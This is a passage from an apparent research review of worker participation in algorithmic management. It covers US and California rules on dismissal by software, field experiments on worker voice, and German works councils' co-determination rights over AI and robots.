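The United States has no national equivalent, and existing rules mostly protect particular groups of workers. Washington State's law covers ride-hailing drivers, and Seattle's 2025 ordinance covers workers for other apps that have at least 250 workers. Uber and Instacart asked the courts to suspend the ordinance while they challenge it. A federal appeals court refused in March 2026, according to the city's announcement, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

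Bills to protect employees in general have made less progress. In 2025 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would burden businesses that use harmless tools. Its sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a new version in 2026. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that included a right to appeal to a human against harmful AI decisions in employment and other fields, but the state postponed the law before it took effect.

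California's privacy regulator has gone further than the state legislature. Regulations it completed in September 2025 impose new duties, from January 2027, on larger businesses that use software in place of human judgement for significant decisions, including dismissals. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, examines it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business can refuse to let people opt out of the software if it offers them an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result, so some employers may create an appeal procedure mainly to keep using the software.

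## Workers taking part in design and rollout

Direct participation gives workers themselves, not only their union or works council, some influence while the firm is choosing, testing or adjusting a tool. An appeal might get the agent with the faulty phone line her job back, but her colleagues could have told the firm about the lines before it switched the software on.

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces worker participation in design to Scandinavia in the 1970s. Researchers and trade unions there ran joint projects because they feared that computers would replace skilled workers or leave them with duller jobs. Their approach, which became known as participatory design, treated workers as experts in their own work and gave them influence over the technology. Firms now also use "participation" for much weaker arrangements.

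### Five forms of participation

| Form | What the worker supplies | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Being asked | Opinions and complaints | Anything management chooses to act on, or nothing |
| Testing a pilot | Errors that appear in real work | Faults and settings, and sometimes the launch itself |
| Adjusting the output | Judgement about a particular case | One score, shift or forecast |
| Setting objectives | Views on what the tool should reward | What the software measures and aims for |
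| Proposing uses | Knowledge of which tasks are tedious or go wrong | Which tools the firm buys or builds |

Call-centre agents who think the scoring software penalises everyone on the billing line can say so in a survey. A pilot lets them test this by running the software on a month of calls without consequences and comparing scores across lines. If the firm lets them adjust the output, they can correct a misjudged call, but the software will keep scoring billing calls badly. Agents who help set the objectives can argue for scoring whether the customer's problem was solved instead of counting words. If they can propose uses, they might suggest that software write their after-call notes and people do the scoring.

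Asking workers for their views is the easiest form of participation for a firm to offer. Partnership on AI's *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* describes how IBM interviewed employees about how they would want AI used in their jobs, and how EXL, a data and AI company, surveyed 5,500 employees about its internal rules for AI. Partnership on AI, which campaigns for worker voice, concludes that clear rules improve both compliance and innovation. But it interviewed company leaders, so the cases are better evidence of what the firms intended than of what employees got.

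Workers less often help set a system's objectives. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Software recommends loans to the lenders. In three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions, the employees helped choose measures of whether the recommendations are just, for use on an internal dashboard. The researchers don't report whether the measures changed any recommendations. The software doesn't manage these employees, and no borrowers took part in the workshops.

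Elmqvist and colleagues cite two 2023 reviews of participation in AI projects of all kinds. Fernando Delgado's team found that most participation happens late, after developers have made the main design decisions. Eric Corbett's team found that most projects inform or consult people without sharing control. A call-centre agent who joins late might get a word removed from the list of scored words but probably couldn't stop the firm from scoring words.

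### Knowledge and ownership

Participation could improve results because workers know things that designers don't. Call-center agents, for example, know that the lines drop when it rains and that customers who say "ridiculous" are talking about the bill, not the agent. If this is why participation helps, the gains come from a better tool, so agents who never went to a meeting should benefit too.

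Participation could also help because people support what they helped to make. If so, agents who chose the word list would use the software more willingly even if their list were no better than the vendor's, and the benefit should be limited to those who took part.

An experiment could separate the effect of a better tool from the effect of taking part in its design by randomly assigning teams to three groups. The first group helps design a tool and then uses it, the second gets the same tool without having helped design it, and the third gets the vendor's standard version. Suppose the first group solves 12% more customers' problems than the third, and the second solves 8% more (invented numbers). The better tool would then account for 8 points and taking part for the other 4. Some of those 4 points could still come from practice, since people who design a tool also spend more time learning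 it, so the second group should get equally long training.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on software that schedules or scores workers. The best causal evidence on participation comes from field experiments in factories and small firms, which bear only indirectly on the two routes.

### Experiments without AI

The classic study is also the least reliable. In 1947 Lester Coch and John French studied changes to jobs and piece rates at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) reconstructs what happened. Managers told 18 pressers about their new job and piece rate and let them ask questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design the new jobs and set production rates. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone took part.

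Three of the 18 pressers (17%) quit within 40 days, and the rest held back their output. Coch and French reported that no one in the participating groups quit, and that output in the groups where everyone took part rose to about 14% above its previous level. Two and a half months later, 13 of the original pressers were allowed to take part fully in another job change, and this time their output recovered quickly.

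But the groups differed in more than participation. The pressers already had a reputation for restricting output. Managers also gave the participating groups a more dramatic case for cutting costs, showing them two garments and saying that one now sold for half the previous year's price. Desmond and Wilson point out that consumer prices were rising at the time.

The workers had also recently joined a union, largely so that it could negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, a union official, later said that nobody had told the union about the experiment, but the factory's owner disputed this. Workers could help decide how to meet management's goal of higher output, but not whether to accept the goal, and they had no promise of higher pay. Workers in that position may well have useful knowledge and good reason not to share it.

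In 2016 the psychologists Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran an experiment with all 65 sewing groups (1,752 workers, nearly all women) at a Chinese clothing factory. Each group normally began the day with a meeting in which the supervisor lectured and set everyone's targets. Once a week for six weeks, 31 randomly chosen groups instead held a 20-minute discussion of their work, and the supervisor was told not to speak. The other 34 groups kept their usual meetings, with a researcher taking notes so that both sets of groups had an outsider present.

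Workers in the discussion groups earned 10.6% more during the six weeks. The factory paid by the piece, so they also produced more. The difference lasted for nine weeks after the discussions ended. In the 12 weeks after the experiment, 15% of these workers quit, compared with 23% of the others.

Workers' knowledge explains little of the rise in output. Workers in both sets of groups reported knowing about the same number of sewing techniques, and the time groups spent solving problems did not reliably predict their output. Groups that talked more did produce more, even when they talked about something other than production. Wu and Paluck think having a voice was itself motivating. But they didn't randomise how much each group talked, and a lively group might both talk more and sew faster. Improved morale isn't an obvious explanation either, since workers whose attitudes improved were not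 especially likely to raise their output.

The discussions also made workers less deferential. UCLA Anderson Review describes a similar experiment, with similar results, among 172 staff in 32 departments of an American university. In both experiments, participants were less authoritarian and more critical of authority in society a month later. An employer that hopes participation will make staff accept whatever software it buys might find that they ask harder questions about it.

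Workers may also value being asked for their views even when nothing changes as a result. *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2021) describes a study of about 2,000 workers at Shahi Exports, India's largest clothing exporter, around the time of its annual pay rise. Workers had expected about $23 more a month and got about $6. The firm then invited a random half of them to take a confidential survey about their job, pay and supervisor.

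Over the next five months, the invited workers were about 20% less likely to quit at any given time. The effect was largest among the workers most disappointed by the pay rise. Adhvaryu and colleagues equate the effect with that of paying another $30 a month, around a fifth of these workers' pay. The survey cost about $3,500 and saved the firm about $7,200 in recruitment and training.

Management saw no results until the researchers had finished measuring, so the effect can't have come from managers using what workers told them. A sense of ownership doesn't explain it either, because the workers hadn't made anything. They may have stayed because they felt respected or because they expected improvements, and five months may be too short to see such hopes fade. The average effect is also somewhat fragile. It shrinks and loses statistical significance without controls for individual differences,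 especially how long people had worked there, and the researchers did not publish an analysis plan beforehand. The result for the most disappointed workers is more robust.

The survey helped the firm, but its effect on the workers is less clear. They stayed at the same pay in jobs they might otherwise have left, and some of them may have missed out on better jobs elsewhere.

An experiment at a Chinese car manufacturer also supports the knowledge route. Workers in randomly chosen teams evaluated their managers every month. The experiment covered 76 teams and 1,250 workers, according to J-PAL's *Worker Evaluations of Managers and Productivity in China*. *Improving Management Through Worker Evaluations* (Cai and Wang, 2023) reports that teams that evaluated their managers became more productive, fewer of their workers left and those who stayed were happier. Turnover fell by half, according to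 *Why Workers Should Evaluate Their Managers* in Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by Wang's own business school.

Cai and Wang attribute the results mainly to managers, who learned from the evaluations and changed their behavior. Adhvaryu and colleagues describe the feedback as part of the managers' incentive pay, so the managers may also have had a financial reason to listen. If so, an employer who surveys agents about scoring software shouldn't expect the same results unless someone who can change the software has a similar reason to read the answers.

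The largest experiment, reported in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026), was about safety and involved Chile's largest workplace safety organisation and 12,761 firms with up to 50 workers. Experts from the organisation visited each firm and sent its owner or chief executive a safety plan. A month after the visit, a randomly chosen set of firms also got a letter urging the manager to work with staff on safety. The letter came with 20 pamphlets for workers that described the firm's main risks, mentioned the plan and invited workers to get involved.

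Accidents per worker fell by 15% compared with firms that got neither the letter nor the pamphlets, and the effect was still there 15 months later. Accidents also became about 10% less severe. Workers took more safety training, which explains much, but not all, of the reduction. These figures cover every firm that was sent the letter, whether or not the manager handed out the pamphlets, so the effect was probably larger where managers did.

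The experiment shows that an inexpensive attempt to involve workers can improve an outcome that matters to them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of voice, because the pamphlets gave workers information as well as encouragement to speak up. The effect was concentrated in firms with few workers per supervisor, low staff turnover and few competitors, and in firms that already followed some safety practices but not all. It also depended on the manager having received separate information about the firm's own safety record. Brahm and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. If they hold elsewhere, pamphlets are less likely to help in a call centre with large teams and high turnover.

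Brahm and colleagues also describe an experiment by Laura Boudreau (2024), which strengthened factories' safety committees of managers and workers. Compliance with safety rules improved, and workers made fewer visits to the on-site clinics. Safety is a favourable case for participation because managers and workers both want fewer accidents, but they have more to disagree about when a tool sets bonuses or production targets.

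### Adjusting an algorithm and setting its aims

Experiments with algorithms have mostly tested whether having some control over them makes people more willing to use them. In 2018 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published a series of experiments in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts. They could rely on their own judgement or on an algorithm that they knew made mistakes. Many more chose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the change they could make hardly mattered, so they seemed to want some control but not a lot.

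This resembles Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which the chance to change how snacks were divided made the division seem fairer, even though few groups changed anything. Both results are consistent with the ownership route. They also show how an employer could gain workers' acceptance while conceding very little.

A small adjustment can be too weak to correct a serious mistake. The agent who lost her bonus had ten billing calls scored −40 each, which pulled the average of her 100 calls down to −3. If she can move any score by up to five points, correcting those ten calls raises her average only to −2.5, which is still too low for the bonus. But if she adds five points to all 100 calls, her average rises to +2 and she gets the bonus regardless of how good the calls were. Unlike the forecasters, who had a reason to be accurate, she has a reason to raise her own score. For pay decisions,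 a firm would do better to allow large corrections with evidence than small ones without it.

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019, let people influence an algorithm's aims. A charity that collects surplus food had to decide which organisation should get each donation, and the quickest delivery wasn't always the fairest. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, the system then combined the models' rankings using a voting method called the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it ranks.

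Suppose five models rank three food pantries using the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Three models rank the pantries A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two. B receives the food, although a simple majority vote would have chosen A, which three of the five models rank first. The Borda count favours options that few people dislike. Whoever picks the voting method therefore has considerable influence, even when everybody has a vote.

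Participants felt that the models represented their views, and Lee's team reported that both the perceived fairness of the process and the distribution of food improved. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. However, the study covered one charity and had no comparable group that received the algorithm without helping to build it, so it can't separate the benefits of a better algorithm from the benefits of taking part. Most participants were also not employees. A firm that used the method to schedule shifts would have to decide how many votes managers get, and agents could reasonably care more about that than any other part of the process.

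### Good managers as a rival explanation

In non-experimental studies, worker participation and successful AI adoption may be correlated because good managers cause both. A manager who listens to her team probably also trains them well and chooses better software. Her team would then report more participation and more use of AI, even if consulting them had not increased that use.

Earlier research on participation gives another reason for caution. In reviews by John Wagner, Richard Gooding and others, participation and performance correlated at about 0.39 (about 15% shared variance) when the same people reported both, but at only 0.12 (about 1%) when researchers used more than one method. Most of the apparent relationship may therefore come from how people fill in questionnaires.

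*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel that surveyed more than 30,000 American employees repeatedly from 2023 to early 2026. Employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after accounting for demographic differences. Those who got useful feedback at work or trusted their leaders were more likely to see the strategy as clear. Makridis suggests that people judge the strategy by how their managers communicate from day to day, not by official announcements.

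This fits the idea that good management comes first, but the reverse is possible, since employees who often use AI may pay more attention to what the firm says about it. The panel also measures how much people use AI tools, not whether they helped choose them or how they feel about software that scores them.

Makridis also examined how frequent AI use relates to engagement at work. Across the whole panel, the relationship was 0.213 standard deviations more positive among people who saw a clear strategy. That difference fell by about 70%, to 0.064, when he compared the same people at different times, which removes fixed differences between individuals. Some of the drop may come from noisy answers rather than lasting differences between people or their workplaces, because noise tends to make comparisons over time understate real effects. Still, a firm that sees a correlation like the larger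 one in its own staff survey should expect much less from announcing a strategy.

Burnout was 0.115 standard deviations higher among frequent AI users without a clear strategy. A clear strategy offset 0.074 of this, leaving a smaller but still positive link. The pattern was similar, with larger figures, among people who changed employers, but a new job also brings a new boss, pay and colleagues, any of which could affect burnout. Makridis is affiliated with Gallup, which owns the engagement questions he used.

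The factory experiments avoid this problem because they chose at random which groups took part, so good supervisors should have been about equally common in both sets. These experiments support a causal effect of participation, which the Gallup data can't establish. However, none of the factory experiments involved AI, and the experiments with algorithms were too short to show what happens at work. The claim that involving employees makes AI management tools work better is therefore plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

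### Whether algorithmic management discourages speaking up

Participation also depends on workers being willing to speak up. Software that assigns, schedules and evaluates their work may lead them to think that improving it is no longer their job.

*Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management?* (2026) reports a survey of 351 employees and their supervisors at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Employees first described how much the software managed them. Two weeks later, they said how responsible they felt for improving things at work, and two weeks after that, their supervisors rated how often they made suggestions. Employees felt less responsible if the software prescribed their methods (a coefficient of −0.65), arranged their schedule (−0.60) or monitored them (−0.52), and more responsible if it gave them feedback on their results (0.35). Those who felt more responsible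 made more suggestions.

Since supervisors rated the suggestions, employees' general mood can't explain the whole pattern. But nobody assigned the software at random, and it may have managed some jobs more tightly because those jobs already left less room for suggestions. Station managers handed out and collected the questionnaires, which may have made respondents cautious. The sample is also a little odd, as almost 9% of these delivery-station workers reported having a doctorate.

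Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 260 Chinese food-delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers for *Voice in the algorithmic era*. Workers who perceived more algorithmic control said they spoke up more, apparently because they thought the algorithm was fairer. Each worker answered the questions about control, fairness and voice, which may have inflated the link. The fairness questionnaire also asked whether workers could express their views about the algorithm's procedures, which comes close to measuring voice twice.

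Liang and colleagues' interviews with 22 workers were much gloomier than their survey. Interviewees described malicious customer complaints that nobody checked, suggestions that changed nothing and a fear of losing their only realistic source of income. One called feedback "just a facade", and many had stopped raising problems.

The Meituan study is better evidence on speaking up because the supervisors' ratings are separate from the workers' own opinions, but neither study can show that software makes workers speak up less. If it does, firms that wait for suggestions once a system is running will hear least from the workers it controls most closely. Asking everyone during a pilot, before the software sets any schedules or scores, would avoid part of that problem.

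The response to a suggestion probably matters too. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, workers who saw the algorithm as fair were more likely to speak up, but mainly if they thought the platform valued their suggestions. One rider they interviewed had told his station manager about a problem with a merchant, who improved for a few days and then went back to the old way of working. That gave the rider little reason to report the problem again.

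## Consultation and co-determination through works councils

A German works council, elected by the staff, has legal rights that bind the manager, whereas a worker who reports a problem on her own depends on a manager choosing to act. For some decisions, the employer only has to hear the council's views. For others, including the use of software that can monitor staff, the council has a right of co-determination, which means the employer needs either the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation committee.

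### How a council deals with a new AI system

If a German call centre plans to score agents' calls with software and tie bonuses to the scores, it must tell its works council in good time. Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act also requires it to hand over the relevant documents and discuss the likely effects on staff while the plan can still change. Parliament added a reference to AI to this section in 2021, one of three in the Act according to JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*.

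Most council members are agents, not software specialists, so they may need an outside expert. A council normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, as Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* explains. The employer pays, though the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

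Because the software can record what each agent does, the employer also needs the council's agreement under section 87. The section covers equipment "designed" to monitor employees, but the courts apply it to any equipment that could do so. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, tells firms that AI systems therefore normally require co-determination, even where monitoring is only a theoretical possibility.

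If the negotiations succeed, the two sides sign a works agreement, which binds the employer and covers all the workplace's employees. In the call centre, it might allow managers to use the scores for coaching but not for discipline, and exclude calls cut off by a faulty line. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, and *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), from the Bochum research centre HUMAINE, offer guidance on drafting a works agreement.

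If the employer and the works council cannot agree, either side can call in the conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair joins them. The chair abstains from the first vote and, if it is tied, votes in a second. The committee's ruling takes the place of an agreement. If the employer switches the software on without an agreement or a ruling, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

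### The right to be heard and the right to refuse

The same piece of software can involve several decisions, and the council's power differs from one to the next.

| Decision in the call centre | What the council can demand | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the software | Information and consultation | The employer decides |
| Using it in a way that could monitor agents | Agreement | The conciliation committee decides |
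| Setting shift times or bonus rates | Agreement | The conciliation committee decides |
| Setting criteria for choosing whom to dismiss, even if AI draws them up | Agreement | The conciliation committee decides |
| Dismissing one agent | A hearing beforehand | The employer decides, but the agent can sue |

Even where the employer needs the council's agreement, the council doesn't have a veto, because the committee might approve the scoring software with conditions the council dislikes. But the employer can't simply go ahead, as it could if it only had to consult. The risk of a slow and unpredictable ruling gives both sides a reason to compromise.

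The council can also use its strong rights to bargain over matters where its rights are weak. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) points out that the council has no mandate to negotiate wages, but employers may cooperate on pay because they need its cooperation on other matters. An employer that wants a quick agreement on call scoring might offer training or a promise not to cut jobs.

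Many German workers have no works council. Employees may elect one in workplaces with at least five permanent employees, but they have to take the initiative. In 2015, 41% of workers had a council at their workplace. The share was 89% in workplaces with more than 500 employees and 9% in those with between five and 50.

### How often employers involve their councils

The best recent figures come from two telephone surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research centre in Berlin. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) covers 385 companies surveyed in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The researchers interviewed a manager at every company and a works council member, usually the chair, at 224 companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025. Every company had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the sample concentrated on industries where AI is most useful.

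In 2025, 53% of the council members said their company involved them when it introduced new technology, 44% when it monitored the technology's use and 35% when it planned the technology. Councils, like individual workers, tend to be involved late. Section 90 requires employers to consult councils at the planning stage, so if the answers are accurate, many employers are neglecting this duty.

An older survey by the service-sector union ver.di had similar results. In 2019, almost two-thirds of the representative bodies surveyed had no part in planning and introducing AI, and a third did not know whether their employer used any, according to *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023).

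Councils have become better prepared, as the table shows.

| Reported by council members | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| They had enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| The council had done nothing to build up knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
| The council had used its right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
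| Management and council disagreed about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| The company had an agreement specifically on AI | 4 companies | 31 companies |

The rise from four agreements to 31 is not a result of surveying different companies, because the number also rose from two to 12 among the 160 companies that took part in both years. But 31 is only about 13% of the 233 companies where the researchers interviewed a council member, while 62% of all the companies surveyed in 2025 had at least one AI application in regular use. Some companies without such an agreement regulate AI through general IT agreements. The count also doesn't show how strict the agreements are.

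Few works councils use the expert the law offers them. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack link the growing disputes over what counts as AI to the cost of that expert. A council gets one almost automatically if a roster program, for example, counts as AI, but otherwise has to argue for one. The label doesn't affect the monitoring rule, because section 87 applies to any software that can track staff.

### Involvement and acceptance

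Between the two surveys, the share of council members who rated employees' acceptance of AI as high or very high rose from 28% to 40%. Among managers it rose from 15% to 25%. In the 2024 survey, acceptance was higher where companies involved the council and the staff.

These ratings of employee acceptance come from managers and council members, not from the employees themselves. A council chair who helped to introduce a system has some reason to believe that colleagues are happy with it. Good relations at a company could also lead to both involvement and acceptance. Every company in the survey had a council, so the results can't show whether staff accept AI more readily with a council than without one.

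Acceptance rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 but councils' involvement did not, so the growth in acceptance probably has other causes. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack mention people's growing private use of chatbots, and that many firms use the time AI saves to improve products or reduce overtime. Among firms that reported productivity gains, 70% of managers said the gains had reduced overtime and 40% said they had led to staff cuts.

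Companies also used AI mostly for purposes other than algorithmic management. It was most common in IT, for example to watch for security threats, and in administration. Only a quarter of companies used or were testing it in human resources. Employees who like having software draft their reports may feel differently about software that grades their calls.

In *The impact of AI on the workplace*, Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States. They found that consultation was associated with better outcomes for workers. According to Lane's Korean-language summary, the fieldwork took place in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

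Cazes reports that where companies consulted workers or their representatives about new technology, respondents were 9 percentage points more likely to say AI had improved health and safety. She attributes the answers to workers, but according to the chart's note, employers answered the question. If the note is right, the finding shows only that employers who consult their staff are more likely to report such improvements.

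Even when workers answer the survey, employers choose whether to consult, so the firms that consult may be better run. Suppose that 60% of workers at well-run firms and 40% at badly run firms say AI made their work safer, whether or not anyone consulted them (invented numbers). If 70% of the workers at firms that consult are at well-run ones, against 25% at firms that don't, then 54% and 45% respectively will report an improvement, a 9-point gap even though consultation had no effect. The survey also leaves out workers who left because of the AI, and they may have had the worst experiences. Cazes adds that being consulted may make people see the AI more favourably even if little about it has changed.

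Cazes also analysed a 2019 European survey of 45,420 workplaces, which asked about working conditions rather than opinions of AI. Workplaces that used robots, wearable devices or software to direct or monitor staff reported less heavy lifting than other workplaces, and this difference was 3 points larger where there was a works council. However, the definition of AI was very broad, and where monitoring software was used, representation was associated with more repetitive arm movements, perhaps because workers in such jobs are more likely to organise.

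Earlier OECD research found better working environments where staff could talk directly with managers, whether or not they also had a works council. Having only a council was not linked to a better working environment. Employees may rely on a council alone mainly where managers won't talk to them, but the result at least gives councils a reason to press for direct participation instead of replacing it.

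### Consultation over a simulated system

An experiment can avoid the problem that better employers may be more likely to consult. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, ran one for the OECD with workers at three German manufacturing firms. Participants used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers could alter in ways that affected both productivity and the quality of the work. Workers, managers and council representatives then discussed how the system should operate. They agreed on a design that they thought would improve job quality while keeping the productivity gains.

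A call centre could similarly let agents and managers try several versions of the scoring software before buying it. They might find that dropping the penalty for long calls makes the work much less stressful and costs little. Discussing a simulation also involves the council at the planning stage, when employers involve it least, according to the Weizenbaum surveys.

The participants agreed and believed productivity would hold up, but the experiment did not show that a factory produced as much with the new design. Agreement is probably easier when no one's bonus depends on the outcome. The three firms willing to host the experiment may also have unusually good relations with their councils. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

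### What councils did when robots arrived

Findeisen and colleagues provide much stronger evidence on outcomes, though on industrial robots rather than AI. They used a yearly survey of about 15,000 German workplaces to identify plants that first used robots between 2015 and 2018. They linked the survey to official records of each employee's jobs and wages, so they could follow people who left.

Plants that buy robots tend to be larger and more productive than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers instead paired each production worker in a plant that adopted robots with a worker in a plant that never had. Both workers had the same sex, industry, type of occupation, full-time or part-time status and German citizenship status, and their plants either both had a works council or both lacked one. Their wages, experience and plant size were similar. This left 17,721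 workers in 718 plants. All were aged 25 to 60 and had been at their plant for at least two years.

The researchers then followed the workers from four years before the robots arrived until three years after. This design is called an event study. If the two groups' careers ran in parallel until the robots came and then diverged, the robots are a likely cause. To estimate the council's role, they compared the effect of robots in plants with and without a council. The table illustrates the calculation with invented percentages, chosen to match the researchers' estimate.

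| Share of workers still at the plant after three years | Robots | No robots | Effect of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works council | 92% | 88% | +4 points |
| No works council | 88% | 88% | 0 points |

The two effects differ by 4 points, which is about what Findeisen and colleagues found. Without a council, workers exposed to robots also became about 1 point less likely to have a job anywhere. For workers aged 55 or over, the fall was about 3 points, and councils prevented most of it. Younger workers who lost their jobs generally found new ones.

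Councils had no effect on wages on average. Wages for workers doing routine manual tasks were about 3.5% higher in plants with a council, because their pay held steady there and fell in plants without one. Wages for older workers followed a similar pattern, but the estimate is imprecise.

The effect of works councils on job retention was concentrated in the quarter of plants where replacement workers were easiest to find. Where labour was scarce, firms kept their workers with or without a council. So a council may help most when workers have little bargaining power of their own.

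Some of the burden may have fallen on people outside the plant. When the robots arrived, plants with a council hired fewer new workers than plants without one, though total employment growth did not differ. A job seeker could reasonably think that the council had protected its voters by making it harder for her to get a job.

The researchers also compared robot-adopting plants that had a council with those that did not. The table shows how far ahead the plants with a council were, after allowing for industry, size, age and the share of highly skilled staff. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

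| Lead of plants with a works council | Before the robots | As they arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who received training | 4.9 points | 14.5 points* | 7.0 points |
| Value added per worker (logarithm) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26* |

A difference of 0.26 log points is about 30% more value added per worker. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a council makes it costly to replace people, so firms buy only robots that bring large gains. Plants with councils had about as many robots per worker as plants without them, but the share of large, fenced-off robots, which are usually more productive, was 17 percentage points higher. Workers who feel secure may also be more willing to learn skills useful only at their own plant.

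Findeisen and colleagues don't claim that councils caused the extra training and productivity, since these figures compare at most a few hundred plants. The estimate of productivity before the robots arrived is also so imprecise that much of the apparent rise could be noise. The result for job retention is firmer, but it assumes that any other changes when robots arrived were similar in plants with and without councils. If plants with councils bought robots to expand while the others bought them to cut costs, more workers would stay at the plants with councils even if the councils did nothing. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for plant size and for investment in buildings and computers, although the estimates became less precise.

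### Why robots may not predict AI

Cazes points out that an employer may not treat AI as new technology that requires consultation, because it can arrive as an update to software the firm already has. A robot, by contrast, arrives on a particular day and takes over physical tasks. The employer may also be unable to answer the works council's questions because the vendor hasn't told it how the system works. An AI system can also keep changing after the employer and works council have signed an agreement.

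Robots mainly put jobs at risk, and councils are best known for defending job security. Call-scoring software might instead leave every agent employed but make the work more stressful or the bonuses less fair. Wage and employment records would show little of this. Many call centres also have high turnover, whereas the production workers in the robot study had been at their plant for 13 to 15 years on average.

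Works councils might be able to do more about AI than about ordinary robots in one respect. An ordinary robot doesn't necessarily monitor anyone, so the employer may only have to consult the council about it. Software that scores workers does monitor them, so the council can insist on agreement. Researchers are only starting to measure whether councils use that power well. A project described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* will combine German firms' records with new employer surveys, but it runs until September 2028.

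### More monitoring where workers have representatives

In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023) found that European workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 3.6 percentage points more likely to use data analytics to monitor employees' performance than those without one, after allowing for country, industry, size and other differences. They used a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces, about 27% of which monitored performance this way.

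Belloc and colleagues explain this with a model in which representation makes monitoring more costly but less resented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring software would bring a firm €100,000 in better information and discipline, but cost €50,000 to introduce and €60,000 in lost effort from resentful staff. The firm would lose €10,000, so it doesn't buy the software. If an agreement limits how managers can use the data, the benefit falls to €80,000 and negotiations raise the cost of introduction to €55,000, but resentment costs only €15,000. The firm now gains €10,000 and buys the software. They report that case studies of negotiations in Germany and Norway seem to fit this account.

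Other explanations are possible, including that workers organise because their employer monitors them. To test this, Belloc and colleagues used laws that give workers a right to representation, or a stronger one, once a workplace reaches a certain size. Workplaces just above and just below the threshold should be similar in other ways. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, they found that representation and monitoring were each 4.6 percentage points more common above it than below.

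If the threshold affects monitoring only by creating representative bodies, these numbers imply that every workplace that gained such a body because of the threshold also started monitoring, which is hard to believe. Chance may have inflated the second figure, or other rules that start at the same size may also affect monitoring. The effect on monitoring was no longer statistically significant among workplaces within three employees of the threshold. The comparison therefore adds little to the original correlation, though it makes it less likely that representatives greatly reduce monitoring.

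Using 2016 data, *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) found that German workplaces with a works council generally had less digital technology than those without one. Among workplaces where many people do physically demanding work, however, those with a council had more. Councils may welcome machines that lift heavy loads but be warier of those that mainly benefit the employer.

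The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Genz and colleagues measured digital technology in general in one country, while Belloc and colleagues studied performance monitoring across Europe. Employers in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands need the works council's approval for monitoring technology, but employee representatives in many other countries have only a right to information and consultation. Those representatives may be less able to resist monitoring, though their involvement may still make staff less hostile to it.

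More monitoring isn't necessarily worse for workers, since an agreement may limit what managers do with the data. But the European survey recorded whether a workplace monitored its staff, not under what rules. If representation mainly makes workers more willing to accept monitoring, the employer gets its software and workers benefit only from the limits their representatives obtained.

### Do councils cause delay?

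Employers complain less about the principle of co-determination than about the time it takes. The BVAU, an association of in-house employment lawyers, told the German parliament during the debate on the 2021 amendment that the effort of negotiating IT agreements was "immense". It said the result was often only a promise not to use any data on performance or behaviour, and that an automatic right to an expert would increase the effort. Bitkom argued that existing co-determination rules already covered AI.

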